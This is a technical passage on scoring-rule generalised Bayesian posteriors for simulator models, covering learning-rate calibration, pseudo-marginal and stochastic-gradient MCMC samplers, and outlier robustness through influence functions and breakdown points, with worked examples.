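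Different parameters can need different rates, so the user has to decide which interval matters. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), which uses a calibration method by Ryan Martin and Nicholas Syring, distinguishes between calibrating an interval to cover a population quantile and calibrating it to contain a required share of the population. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) matches the posterior variance of one chosen quantity to an estimate of its sampling variance. In the CRPS example, a perfect match would give w = 1.69 for the mean and 5.73 for the standard deviation. According to the paper, correct coverage also requires the estimate and the relevant posterior quantiles to be approximately normal.

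Errors in w noticeably affect the width and coverage of intervals. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) multiplied a calibrated rate by factors from 0.25 to 4. Lower rates made the intervals too wide, and higher rates led to substantial undercoverage. That experiment used a different loss, but the large-sample formula implies the same pattern for kernel scores, since multiplying w by 4 halves the width of every interval. The paper also warns that bootstrap calibration can fail in some settings.

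### Pseudo-marginal MCMC

The posterior rarely has a closed form, so users draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A chain moves step by step through the parameter values and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For a simulator, the total score at each θ is itself unknown and has to be estimated. Pseudo-marginal MCMC does this as follows:

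1. Start from a parameter value θ and an estimate of its unnormalised posterior density.
2. Propose a new value θ′ by taking a small random step from θ.
3. Simulate m outcomes from P_θ′ and use them to compute the fair score Ŝ for every observation.
4. Estimate the density at θ′ as π(θ′) exp{−w Σᵢ Ŝ(yᵢ)}.
5. Divide this by the stored estimate for θ. Move to θ′ with a probability equal to the ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. If the move fails, stay at θ and keep the old estimate.

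Exponentiating the unbiased fair score introduces bias. If the error in the estimated total is roughly normal with variance v(θ), the chain samples from the scoring-rule posterior multiplied by exp{w²v(θ)/2}. Parameter values with noisy estimates therefore get too much weight. The variance grows with the number of observations and shrinks with the number of simulations, m. Pacchiardi, Khoo and Dutta prove that the chain's target approaches the intended posterior as m goes to infinity. For finite m, updating on two batches of data in turn is also not guaranteed to give the same result as updating on both at once.

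The second problem is that the chain can get stuck. Suppose the estimate of w times the total score has a standard deviation of 2, and at one step it comes out three standard deviations too low. The stored density is then e⁶, or about 400, times too high. The chain rejects almost every proposal until another estimate is too low by nearly as much.

Pacchiardi and colleagues measured both effects on the g-and-k distribution, whose four parameters control location, scale, skewness and tail weight. It is easy to simulate, but its density takes a lot of computation. The table gives the share of accepted moves for a version with five correlated quantities and ten observations.

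| Simulations per step, m | Energy score | Gaussian kernel score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 17.0% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 19.4% | 7.8% |
| 500 | 21.7% | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 21.6% | 12.2% |

A few hundred simulations per step were usually enough. In the version with one quantity, the summed posterior variance of the four parameters under the energy score fell from 3.98 with 10 simulations per step to 3.36 with 1,000, so the chain with 10 sampled from too wide a distribution.

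For most of their other pseudo-marginal runs, the researchers used a correlated version, which divides the m simulations into groups and redraws the random numbers for only one group at each step. Successive estimates therefore share most of their error, which largely cancels in the ratio. Even so, with one quantity the chain ran satisfactorily only up to 100 observations.

### Stochastic-gradient MCMC

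Stochastic-gradient MCMC avoids the accept-or-reject step. It uses the gradients through samples that also train generative networks. Let U(θ) = −log π(θ) + w Σᵢ S(P_θ, yᵢ). The simplest version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. Draw fresh random noise and run it through the simulator to get m outcomes.
2. Differentiate the fair scores through those outcomes to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient of U.
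3. Move θ by −ε/2 times that gradient and add normal noise with variance ε.

Without the added noise, this would be gradient descent, and θ would settle near the minimum. The noise keeps it moving, and for very small steps ε it visits parameter values in proportion to the posterior. The gradient is unbiased even with few simulations, so the method does not share the pseudo-marginal chain's bias from exponentiating a noisy score. But it has errors of its own, because ε is not zero and the gradient noise adds extra movement. (The 2024 paper defines U with the opposite sign in its main text. This is presumably a slip, since the chain would then move towards worse scores.)

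Pacchiardi, Khoo and Dutta used two refinements. The adaptive version gives θ a momentum and a friction term that increases when θ moves too fast, which compensates for the gradient noise. The preconditioned version uses a running average of squared gradients to set each parameter's step size separately, which helps when there are many parameters.

The chain never rejects a step, so it cannot stick in the same way, but a narrow posterior still requires small steps. In the test with one quantity, the tuned step size for the energy score fell from 0.03 with one observation to 0.000003 with 400. With steps that small, a chain that starts far from the posterior would take a long time to reach it, so the researchers began this test with 250 steps of ordinary optimisation. The method also requires a differentiable simulator, which rules out discrete data and thresholds, whereas pseudo-marginal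 MCMC works with any simulator.

### How the samplers compared

On ten observations from the univariate g-and-k distribution, the pseudo-marginal and adaptive gradient samplers each ran for 110,000 steps with 500 simulations per step. They produced similar posteriors, though the pseudo-marginal one was slightly broader. Pacchiardi and colleagues measured the distance between the samples and the exact target with a kernelized Stein discrepancy, which requires only the gradient of the log target. The adaptive gradient sampler converged faster and ended closer to the target. With up to 400 observations, its posteriors concentrated near the true parameter values for both the energy and the kernel score.

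The researchers also compared the scores with Bayesian synthetic likelihood, a method that treats the data, or summaries of them, as normally distributed. On raw data, its posterior is the scoring-rule posterior for the Dawid–Sebastiani score with w = 1. With five quantities, its chain failed to converge beyond 10 observations on raw data and beyond 50 on summaries. The energy and kernel posteriors concentrated with up to 400 observations.

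Much of this advantage could come from the sampler, because synthetic likelihood has no unbiased gradient and had to use the pseudo-marginal chain. But the choice of score also matters, because the energy and kernel scores ran under the same chain on raw data with up to 100 observations. With only 20 observations, synthetic likelihood reached an acceptance rate of just 5%, even with 30,000 simulations per step.

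### Lorenz96 and its neural component

Lorenz96 is a simplified model of the atmosphere in which variables arranged in a ring influence their neighbours. The full model has slow and fast variables. A common simplification keeps the slow ones and replaces the effect of the fast ones with a straight-line function plus random noise, which leaves three unknown parameters.

Pacchiardi, Khoo and Dutta simulated ten series from the simplified model, each with eight variables and 20 time steps. They compared the energy-score posterior with approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which keeps parameter values whose simulated data come close to the observed data. Each method used 250,000 simulations. The energy-score posterior gave more probability to values near the true parameters than ABC did, whether ABC used the raw series or six summary statistics. Its predictions also matched the observed series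 better.

A harder test used data from the full model, with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. The researchers replaced the straight line with a small neural network, for a total of 111 parameters, and sampled them with the preconditioned method. The neural version had better energy scores than the linear one.

The test shows that the sampler can handle over a hundred parameters, but it is weak evidence that the neural model forecasts better. Each fit used one series of about 20 time steps, or roughly 160 numbers, and the researchers evaluated the predictions on that same series. A model with 111 parameters could do well there by fitting noise. The predictive comparison with ABC has the same weakness, and it also used the score that one of the two methods had minimised. The higher probability near the true parameters is better evidence.

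### The relation to approximate Bayesian computation

ABC and generalised Bayes are closely related. Let Δ be the discrepancy between simulated and observed data, which varies between simulations. ABC can weight each simulation by exp(−Δ/h), where h is a tolerance, and then average the weights. A generalised posterior can instead average the discrepancies first and use exp(−w E Δ) as the weight.

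Järvenpää, Corander and Pesonen (2025), in *Surrogate-based ABC matches generalized Bayesian inference under specific discrepancy and kernel choices*, show when the two agree. If Δ is normally distributed for each θ, the negative logarithm of the average ABC weight is

E Δ/h − Var(Δ)/(2h²).

If the variance is also the same for every θ, the second term cancels and the ABC posterior equals the generalised posterior with w = 1/h. Otherwise, ABC gives more weight to parameter values with more variable discrepancies. The pseudo-marginal chain has a similar bias because it also averages the exponential of a random quantity.

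An expected discrepancy is not necessarily a proper score. If the discrepancy Δ is the distance between a simulated outcome and the observed one, the loss is only the first term of the energy score. For a normal model with the right mean and an unknown standard deviation, the generalised posterior would then concentrate on a standard deviation of zero.

*Generalized Bayesian Inference for Scientific Simulators via Amortized Cost Estimation* trains a neural network to predict the expected distance for any parameter value and data set. MCMC can then run without further simulations, which are the main computational burden of pseudo-marginal MCMC. But a user who wants to learn about the spread of the outcomes would still need a distance that does not favor overconfident forecasts.

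### Learning an environment and choosing actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning*, use a generative network to predict the environment's next state from the current state and action. They add up the scores of these one-step forecasts to form a prequential posterior (from "predictive" and "sequential") over the network's parameters. The posterior after each episode becomes the prior for the next, so they don't need to score earlier data again. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) also builds such a posterior with the energy score.

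Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws one parameter value from the posterior and chooses the policy that would be best if that value were true. Sinha Roy and her co-authors instead average the estimated value of each action over several posterior draws. They prove an error bound for this average when the set of actions is finite, and also apply the method to continuous actions, without a theoretical guarantee. They sample the posterior with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of parameter values towards the posterior rather than running a single chain.

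*Signature-Informed Selection Detection* (2025) applies a scoring-rule posterior to population genetics, using a kernel score designed to compare whole paths over time.

### Shrinkage priors for generative models

A network often has far more parameters than there are observations, so the prior has a strong influence. Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta (2026), in *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models*, combine the energy score with a horseshoe prior, which pulls most parameters close to zero but leaves a few free to be large. Each parameter has a normal prior whose standard deviation is the product of its own scale and a scale shared by all parameters, and all the scales are unknown. The sampler alternates between updating the parameters by stochastic-gradient MCMC with the scales fixed and drawing the scales from their exact distributions given the parameters.

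The first test used linear regression with 50 observations, where an exact sampler for ordinary Bayes is available. Both samplers had the same total running time.

| Number of coefficients | Seconds per step, exact | Seconds per step, energy score | Mean log-likelihood, exact | Mean log-likelihood, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.099 | 0.031 | −1.616 | −2.805 |
| 1,000 | 0.674 | 0.031 | −1.830 | −1.626 |
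| 3,000 | 21.9 | 0.035 | −23.29 | −1.612 |

The speed advantage is clear. Sinha Roy and colleagues interpret the log-likelihoods as measures of predictive performance, but that is doubtful. With a noise variance of 4, the log-likelihood per observation can be at most −1.612, and only if every residual is zero. The true coefficients would average about −2.11 on new data. The last row therefore probably shows an almost perfect fit to the 50 observations, which is easy with 3,000 coefficients.

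In the second test, which had separate test data, a network with about 33,000 parameters learned to predict the movements of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With 10 to 100 observations, the horseshoe prior consistently gave better predictions than normal or Student-t priors. In further runs with 50 observations, the average energy score on the test set was about 3 under the horseshoe prior and 78,000 under a standard normal prior.

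The sampler may partly explain such a large gap. Under the normal prior, the prediction errors were no smaller with 1,000 observations than with 50, which suggests that the chain had hardly moved from its starting point in 10,000 very small steps. The horseshoe results improved with more data, but even with 1,000 observations the average R² was −0.47, which is worse than always predicting the mean of the test data. Sinha Roy and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 1 throughout and leave its choice to future work.

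## When the posterior resists outliers, and why

A scoring-rule posterior weights each parameter value by the total score of the observations, so a single outlier can shift it. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the outlier favours some parameter values over others. If the kernel is bounded, an outlier with infinitesimal weight has a limited effect on the posterior density, however far away it lies. The same is true of the energy score for β up to 1 if the tails of the posterior are light enough, but not for β above 1.

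### The posterior influence function

The scoring-rule posterior depends on the data only through the average score L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(P_θ, yᵢ):

π_S(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp{−wn L(θ)}.

We can model an outlier at z by moving a share ε of the observations' weight to z, which statisticians call ε-contamination. If P̂ is the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each observation and δ_z puts all its probability on z, the contaminated distribution is (1 − ε)P̂ + εδ_z. The average score changes from L(θ) to (1 − ε)L(θ) + εS(P_θ, z), while n stays the same.

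The posterior influence function, PIF(z, θ), is the rate at which the posterior density at θ changes as ε rises from zero. *Robust Bayes estimation using the density power divergence* (Ghosh and Basu, 2015) introduced it to study a family of posteriors that requires a model density. A posterior is globally bias-robust if its influence function is bounded over all θ and all z. The term comes from *Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Intractable Likelihoods* (Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2021), which deals with models whose density is known except for its normalising constant.

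The formula for the influence function takes a few lines. Let D_z(θ) = S(P_θ, z) − L(θ), the outlier's score at θ less the average score of the data there. The logarithm of the contaminated posterior density is

log π(θ) − wn[L(θ) + εD_z(θ)] − log Z_ε,

where Z_ε is the integral that makes the density total 1. Differentiating the middle term with respect to ε gives −wnD_z(θ). Differentiating log Z_ε at ε = 0 gives −wn times the posterior mean of D_z. The derivative of a density is the density times the derivative of its logarithm, so

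PIF(z, θ) = −wn π_S(θ) [D_z(θ) − ∫ D_z(θ′) π_S(θ′) dθ′].

The outlier lowers the posterior density at values of θ where D_z is above its posterior mean and raises it where D_z is below. These changes integrate to zero over θ because the outlier only redistributes probability. Adding the same constant to the score at every θ does not change the posterior.

The simplest example has two possible models, N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), with equal prior probabilities. Suppose w = 1 and 20 observations leave the models equally probable under each score. For an outlier at 10, the influence function of the second model is 47.5 under the logarithmic score, 5 under the energy score with β = 1, and practically zero under the Gaussian kernel score with γ = 1. Moving the outlier to 1,000 raises the value under the logarithmic score to nearly 5,000 and leaves the other two unchanged.

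### The theorem for bounded kernels

Pacchiardi and Dutta proved that the kernel-score posterior is globally bias-robust if the kernel and the prior density are bounded. The proof is short for the scores used here. Suppose h(x, y) lies between 0 and M and is zero when x = y, and the prior density never exceeds π_max.

1. The spread term ½E h(X, X′) is the same in S(P_θ, z) as in L(θ), so it cancels in D_z(θ). What remains is E h(X, z) less the average of E h(X, yᵢ). Both lie between 0 and M, so D_z(θ) and its posterior mean lie between −M and M. The square bracket in the influence function is therefore at most 2M in size.
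2. The score is half the squared MMD between P_θ and a single point, so it is never negative. Hence exp{−wnL(θ)} is at most 1, and the posterior density is at most π_max/Z, where Z = ∫ π(θ) exp{−wnL(θ)} dθ.
3. The score is also at most M, so Z is at least exp(−wnM).

Putting these together gives

|PIF(z, θ)| ≤ 2M wn π_max exp(wnM),

which depends on neither z nor θ. The Gaussian kernel has M = 1, and so does the inverse multiquadric kernel.

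Pacchiardi and Dutta prove the result using a lemma by Matsubara and colleagues. The lemma requires a bounded prior density and a loss that is bounded below. It also requires that the largest value of |D_z(θ)| over all z, multiplied by the prior density, be bounded over θ and have a finite integral. D_z can therefore be unbounded over θ, as long as the prior gives little probability to the parameter values where D_z is large.

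The theorem holds even if the model is wrong or the score is not strictly proper. For example, it holds for the kernel that is zero everywhere, which gives a posterior equal to the prior whatever the data. Robustness is valuable only if the posterior also updates on good data, and with the Gaussian kernel score it does, because that score is strictly proper.

The theorem and its proof are in the 2022 preprint. The 2024 journal article by Pacchiardi and colleagues only mentions the result and cites Pacchiardi's doctoral thesis, *Statistical inference in generative models using scoring rules* (2022), for the derivation.

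### The energy score with bounded outcomes

The second half of the theorem is that the energy-score posterior is globally bias-robust for every β between 0 and 2 if the prior density is bounded and no two possible outcomes are more than a distance B apart. The proof is the same, with M = B^β.

This result applies to quantities such as the shares of virus variants, which lie between 0 and 1. It depends more on the outcomes being bounded than on the energy score, because the same argument works at β = 2, where the score is the squared error of the forecast's mean and offers no special protection against outliers. The bound is also weak when the physical range is wide, because it contains the factor exp(wnB^β).

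### Outcomes without a limit

In most applications of the energy score, outcomes have no natural upper limit, so the theorem does not apply. Pacchiardi and Dutta report that the posterior resisted outliers in such examples anyway. The following calculation, which is not part of their theorem, shows when to expect this resistance.

The square bracket in the influence function is the posterior average, over θ′, of D_z(θ) − D_z(θ′). Write X_θ for a draw from P_θ. The outlier enters this difference only through

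E‖X_θ − z‖^β − E‖X_θ′ − z‖^β.

As in the comparison of two forecasters, the triangle inequality limits this quantity. It holds for ‖·‖^β whenever β ≤ 1, and the limit is E‖X_θ − X_θ′‖^β, wherever z lies. The same limit applies to the corresponding terms for the observations yᵢ. If m(θ) stands for E‖X_θ‖^β, the limit is itself at most m(θ) + m(θ′), and therefore

|PIF(z, θ)| ≤ 2wn π_S(θ) [m(θ) + ∫ m(θ′) π_S(θ′) dθ′].

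The right-hand side does not contain z. It is bounded over θ if π_S(θ) and π_S(θ)m(θ) are bounded and the posterior mean of m is finite. These conditions require the posterior to give little probability to parameter values that produce very large outcomes. Because the score is never negative, the posterior density is at most a constant times the prior density, so it is enough for the prior to satisfy these conditions.

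The data alone often give the posterior light tails. For the model N(θ, 1) with β = 1, the average score grows like |θ|, so the posterior density falls off like exp(−wn|θ|). The posterior is then globally bias-robust even with a flat prior, which gives every θ the same density and so has an infinite integral.

For β above 1, the protection fails. When z is very far away, the score difference between two parameter values is approximately

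β‖z‖^(β−1)

times the difference between their forecast means in the direction of z. It grows without limit unless those means agree in that direction. With β = 1.5, moving an outlier from a distance of 100 to 10,000 makes its influence about ten times as large. At β = 1 the difference levels off, and for β below 1 it shrinks towards zero when the two forecasts have the same spread. The usual choice, β = 1, is therefore the largest exponent that keeps the influence of a distant outlier bounded.

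### A general theorem on M-posteriors

Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, reach a similar conclusion for a much wider class of posteriors. Their M-posteriors are the generalised posteriors of the previous section, with any loss summed over the observations. For a scoring-rule posterior, the loss for each observation y is wS(P_θ, y).

The central condition concerns the derivative of the loss with respect to θ, which statisticians call the score function, although it is not a scoring rule. If this derivative is bounded over all outcomes and parameter values, the loss is bounded below and the prior density is bounded, either of two further conditions makes the posterior globally bias-robust:

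- The prior has a finite mean and π(θ)|θ| is bounded.
- The loss is convex in θ and tends to infinity as |θ| does.

Under the second condition, the prior may be flat. Marusic and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the loss is convex and its derivative becomes infinite as the outcome moves away in either direction, the posterior is not globally bias-robust unless the prior puts all its probability on one value.

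The table applies these results to the model N(θ, 1).

| Score | Is the derivative bounded? | Convex and growing without limit in θ? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | No | Yes | Not robust |
| Energy, β between 1 and 2 | No | Yes | Not robust |
| Energy, β = 1 | Yes | Yes | Robust, even with a flat prior |
| Energy, β below 1 | Yes | Not convex | Robust under the first condition |
| Gaussian kernel | Yes | Neither | Robust under the first condition |

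For the energy score with β = 1, the derivative is 2Φ(θ − y) − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1. This agrees with the direct calculation. For the Gaussian kernel, the theorem of Pacchiardi and Dutta assumes less about the prior. For example, it covers a Cauchy prior, which has no mean and so fails the first condition.

The M-posterior theorem can also fail to apply because of the parameterization. Suppose the outcomes are N(0, σ²) and β = 1. The derivative of the score with respect to σ is bounded. If the parameter is τ = log σ instead, the chain rule multiplies the derivative by σ, so it grows without bound as τ increases. The theorem then no longer applies, but the direct bound still does if τ has a proper prior with a bounded density. The score grows in proportion to σ, so the posterior gives very little probability to large values of τ. Simulators commonly have parameters on a logarithmic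 scale, so the direct bound is often easier to check.

### From the density to the posterior mean

The posterior mean can change without limit even when the change in the density is bounded at every θ. The influence on the mean is ∫ θ PIF(z, θ) dθ, so a small change in density far from zero can contribute a great deal. Marusic and colleagues show that for a positive loss with a bounded derivative, a prior with a finite variance is enough to bound the influence on the posterior mean. A prior with a finite mean is enough to bound the influence on the posterior quantiles, and hence on the ends of credible intervals.

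With the Gaussian kernel score and a Cauchy prior on θ, the posterior is globally bias-robust but has no mean. The score is bounded, so even a large data set reduces the prior density in the tails only by a constant factor, and the posterior keeps the Cauchy distribution's heavy tails. In the normal model, the energy score with β = 1 makes the posterior's tails fall exponentially, so the mean exists.

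When the posterior mean exists and is well behaved, its influence function has a simple form. Ghosh and Basu derived it as n times a posterior covariance. For a scoring-rule posterior, it is −wn times the covariance between θ and D_z(θ). As n grows, the posterior variance shrinks like 1/(wn), so w and n cancel, and the influence approaches

−H⁻¹ ∂S(P_θ, z)/∂θ,

evaluated at the minimum-score estimate, where H is the curvature of the expected score. The prior drops out too. For the model N(θ, 1) and an outlier at a distance u above the estimate, this gives:

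| Score | Influence on the posterior mean | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | u | No limit |
| Energy, β = 1 | 1.77[2Φ(u) − 1] | 1.77, approached as u grows |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 | 1.84u exp(−u²/4) | 1.58, at u = 1.41 |

An outlier with 1% of the weight can therefore move the mean by at most about 0.018 under the energy score and 0.016 under the kernel score. The main difference is where the outlier has its largest effect, which is at a great distance under the energy score and well within the range of ordinary data under the kernel score.

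Ghosh and Basu found that an outlier's influence on the ordinary posterior mean is unbounded in most common models when the sample is large. In their alternative, each observation contributes through a small positive power of the model density instead of its logarithm, which bounds this influence in most common models. The alternative requires a density, so it does not work for simulators.

### When a tenth of the data comes from elsewhere

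A larger share of outliers needs a separate calculation. Suppose the model is N(θ, 1), 90% of the observations come from N(1, 1) and the other 10% come from N(z, 1). As the sample grows, the posterior concentrates on the value of θ with the lowest expected score. We write this value as 1 + s, where s is the shift the outliers cause.

Under the logarithmic score, the minimiser is the mean of all the data, so s = 0.1(z − 1). For the other two scores, the shift is the point where the pull of the good data balances the pull of the outliers. With β = 1, the derivative of E|X − Y| for two normal variables gives

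0.9[2Φ(s/√2) − 1] = 0.1[2Φ((z − 1 − s)/√2) − 1].

For the Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, the corresponding equation is

0.9 s exp(−s²/6) = 0.1(z − 1 − s) exp(−(z − 1 − s)²/6).

Solving these numerically gives the following shifts:

| Centre of the outliers, z | Logarithmic | Energy, β = 1 | Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
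| 6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic score, an outlier's pull on θ doubles when its distance doubles. Under the energy score, the pull levels off, because once an observation is far above every plausible θ, raising θ by 0.1 brings the forecast 0.1 closer to it, however far away it is. The median is similar in that it depends on how many observations lie above it, but not on how far above they lie.

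The Gaussian kernel is effectively constant at large distances, so a very distant outlier has the same score at every plausible θ and does not shift the posterior. The shift is largest at moderate distances, peaking at 0.117 when the outliers are centred at about 2.85, less than two standard deviations from the centre of the good data. At z = 2, all three scores give nearly the same answer. An observation at 2 is unremarkable under N(1, 1), so any score that is sensitive to ordinary data is also sensitive to it.

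The kernel's protection against outliers also depends on the bandwidth. With γ = 20, outliers at 10 shift the minimiser by 0.84, almost as much as under the logarithmic score. This posterior is still globally bias-robust, with a bounded influence function, because the Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1 at any bandwidth. But an outlier would have to lie well beyond 20 before its influence began to weaken.

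### Outliers and the estimated spread

Distant outliers lose their pull on the kernel score's estimate of location, but they still affect its estimate of spread. Take the model N(θ, σ²) with both parameters unknown. Suppose that 90% of the data come from N(0, 1), 5% from N(10, 1) and 5% from N(−10, 1). By symmetry, the location estimate stays at 0. The estimates of σ, which should be 1, are:

| Score | Large-sample estimate of σ |
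|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.32 |
| Energy, β = 1 | 1.27 |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 | 1.11 |

The two robust scores still overestimate σ because the distance from the forecast to a very distant outlier hardly depends on σ. Only the 90% of good observations then penalise the extra width, while the score still subtracts half of the full spread. For the energy score, the part of the expected score that depends on σ is approximately

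0.9√(2(1 + σ²)/π) − σ/√π,

which is lowest at σ = 1.27. Moving the outliers from 10 to 1,000 leaves this estimate and the kernel's practically unchanged, whereas the logarithmic score's estimate rises to 316.

Both robust scores therefore limit the error without removing it. The fitted model's forecast distributions will be somewhat too wide for the good data, more so with the energy score than with the kernel score.

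### When outliers approach half of the data

In the location example, very distant outliers with a share ε of the data shift the energy-score minimiser by

√2 Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The shift is 0.20 for a share of 10%, 0.45 for 20%, 0.80 for 30% and 1.37 for 40%, and it grows without bound as the share approaches one half. Under the Gaussian kernel score, the minimiser hardly moves as long as the distant cluster contains less than half of the data. When the share passes one half, the minimiser jumps to the outliers, because nothing in the score identifies the larger group as the wrong one.

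Marusic and colleagues describe such failures with a posterior breakdown point, the smallest share of observations that must be replaced to move the posterior arbitrarily far from the original one. They measure this movement with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Their theorem gives a breakdown point of ½ for a location model with a flat prior and a symmetric, convex loss whose derivative is bounded. The energy score with β = 1 meets these conditions in the normal example, so the theorem agrees with the formula above. The ordinary posterior in the same model breaks down after a single bad observation, even with a normal prior.

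The prior can raise the breakdown point, but this is of limited use because the posterior can still move a long way. A prior with exponential tails gives a breakdown point of at least ½, which approaches ½ as n grows. With lighter tails, such as those of a normal distribution, no amount of bad data can move the posterior infinitely far. But suppose that θ has a standard normal prior, w = 1.69, and all 100 observations move off towards infinity. Each observation's pull on θ is limited to w, so the posterior mean ends up at 100 × 1.69 = 169, which is 169 prior standard deviations from the prior mean.

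Bounded losses such as the Gaussian kernel score have no breakdown point either. They require a proper prior, and if that prior has finite variance, no data can make the posterior's mean or variance arbitrarily large. Marusic and colleagues see this as a drawback because the posterior cannot reveal a catastrophic failure in the data. They recommend robust losses that grow without limit. The energy score with β = 1 fits this description in the location model. The kernel score's jump to the larger cluster supports their concern, since it shows that the posterior can concentrate tightly around the wrong cluster.

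### From an infinitesimal weight to real data

The influence function describes the effect of an infinitesimal weight, but a real outlier has a weight of at least 1/n, so the function only approximates its effect. In the example with two models and 20 observations, suppose an outlier at 10 receives 1% of the weight. Under the logarithmic score, the approximation gives an increase of 0.475 in the second model's probability, while the true increase is 0.37. With 5% of the weight, or one observation in 20, the approximation gives an increase of 2.4, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. The approximation is much more accurate under the energy score, where the approximate and true increases are both 0.05 for 1% of the weight.

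For a bounded kernel, a direct calculation also limits the effect of replacing whole observations. Replacing r of them changes the exponent of the posterior by at most rwM at any θ. After normalisation, the density at any θ can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most

exp(2rwM),

whatever the new values are. For a single replacement, with w = 1 and the Gaussian kernel, that factor is 7.4. With a larger learning rate, it soon becomes useless. Matching the Gaussian kernel score to the energy score in the experiment described in the previous section gave a rate of about 56 under the convention used here. The factor is then e¹¹², which rules out almost nothing. The actual effect of an outlier is usually far smaller than this worst case, but the bound alone cannot establish that.

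The influence function is also proportional to wn, and the density it multiplies becomes taller as the posterior narrows, so a fixed share of outliers does more harm to the credible intervals as the data set grows. In the location example with outliers at 10, the energy-score estimate is off by 0.20 at any large sample size. With w = 1.69, the rate that gives intervals for the mean the right coverage on clean data, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.11 with 100 observations, and the true value of θ is 1.8 posterior standard deviations from the centre. With 1,000 observations, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.034, and the true value is almost 6 away. Under ordinary Bayes with 1,000 observations, it would be about 28 of that posterior's standard deviations away. The energy score is much better, but its 95% interval would still almost never contain the true value.

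The Gaussian kernel score avoids this when the outliers form a distant cluster at 10, but not when they form a closer one at 3. Its correct rate for the mean on clean data is 4.35. At that rate, with 1,000 observations, the shift of 0.12 from the outliers at 3 is about three posterior standard deviations.

All of these bounds apply to the exact scoring-rule posterior. Pacchiardi and Dutta state that their theoretical results do not cover the approximate target of a pseudo-marginal chain. Anyone using a simulator therefore has to check both that the score limits the influence of outliers and that the sampler has come close to the exact posterior.

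## What experiments with contaminated data found

Most experiments agree with the theory about distant outliers. Kernel-score posteriors stay close to the true parameters, energy-score posteriors move somewhat, and ordinary Bayesian posteriors move a long way. Outliers close to the good data cause more trouble, and few experiments check whether the posterior intervals have the right width.

### A normal model with known outliers

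Pacchiardi and Dutta began with the location model N(θ, 1) and a standard normal prior on θ. Each data set had 100 observations, of which 0%, 10% or 20% came from N(z, 1), with z between 1 and 20, and the rest came from N(1, 1). They chose w so that each scoring-rule posterior was about as wide as the ordinary posterior on clean data. Under the convention used here, w was 2 for the energy score with β = 1 and 5.6 for the Gaussian kernel score with bandwidth 0.96.

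In their plots, the kernel posterior hardly moved, the energy posterior moved somewhat, and the ordinary Bayesian posterior shifted markedly as the outliers became more numerous or more distant. The table gives the standard deviations they measured. Its second column gives the expected value of the ordinary posterior mean, which is the expected sum of the observations divided by 101.

| Outliers | Expected mean, ordinary Bayes | SD, ordinary Bayes | SD, energy | SD, kernel |
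|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| 10% at 3 | 1.19 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| 10% at 10 | 1.88 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 10% at 20 | 2.87 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.113 |
| 20% at 3 | 1.39 | 0.099 | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| 20% at 10 | 2.77 | 0.099 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| 20% at 20 | 4.75 | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.116 |

The posterior widths barely indicate that outliers are present. The ordinary posterior is as narrow around 4.75 as around the true value of 1. The other two widen by at most a fifth, which is much less than the energy posterior's likely error. For outliers at 10, the large-sample calculation in the previous section gives an error of about two posterior standard deviations with 10% contamination and four with 20%.

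The kernel posterior is also vulnerable when the outliers are close to the rest of the data. With 20% of the data centred at 3, the same calculation gives shifts of 0.26 for the kernel score, 0.34 for the energy score and 0.40 for the logarithmic score. The kernel posterior would then be more than two standard deviations from the truth.

Pacchiardi and Dutta also tried Bayesian synthetic likelihood, which should give the ordinary Bayesian posterior here because the model is normal. It did on clean data and when the outliers were close to the good data. With more distant outliers, its pseudo-marginal chain got stuck, so outliers can make the sampler fail as well as distort the posterior.

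### The g-and-k model with clean and Cauchy data

With up to 100 observations of clean data from the g-and-k distribution, the energy-score posterior concentrated near the true value of every parameter. The kernel-score posterior concentrated more slowly. With one quantity per observation, it did not concentrate for the skewness parameter, and with five, it stayed flat and noisy for location and scale.

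The bandwidth is probably part of the reason. To set it, Pacchiardi and Dutta drew parameter values from the prior, simulated data from each, and took the median of the median distances. The prior allowed very heavy tails, so the bandwidth was 5.5 for one quantity and 52 for five, although the true scale parameter was only 1.5. With such a large bandwidth, the kernel score responds mainly to errors in the mean.

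The researchers then drew all the observations from a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails than the g-and-k model, and kept the same w and bandwidth. This tests the methods under a wrong model rather than a few bad observations. With one quantity, the energy and kernel posteriors concentrated on similar parameter values. The synthetic likelihood posterior also concentrated, but on different values, especially for scale and tail weight. With five independent Cauchy quantities, the energy and kernel posteriors were again very similar, though neither concentrated for the correlation parameter and the kernel posterior remained rather wide for tail weight.

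The concentration theorem does not cover the energy score in this test, because the score's expected value is infinite for Cauchy data. But the expected difference in score between two parameter values is still finite, and only such differences affect the posterior.

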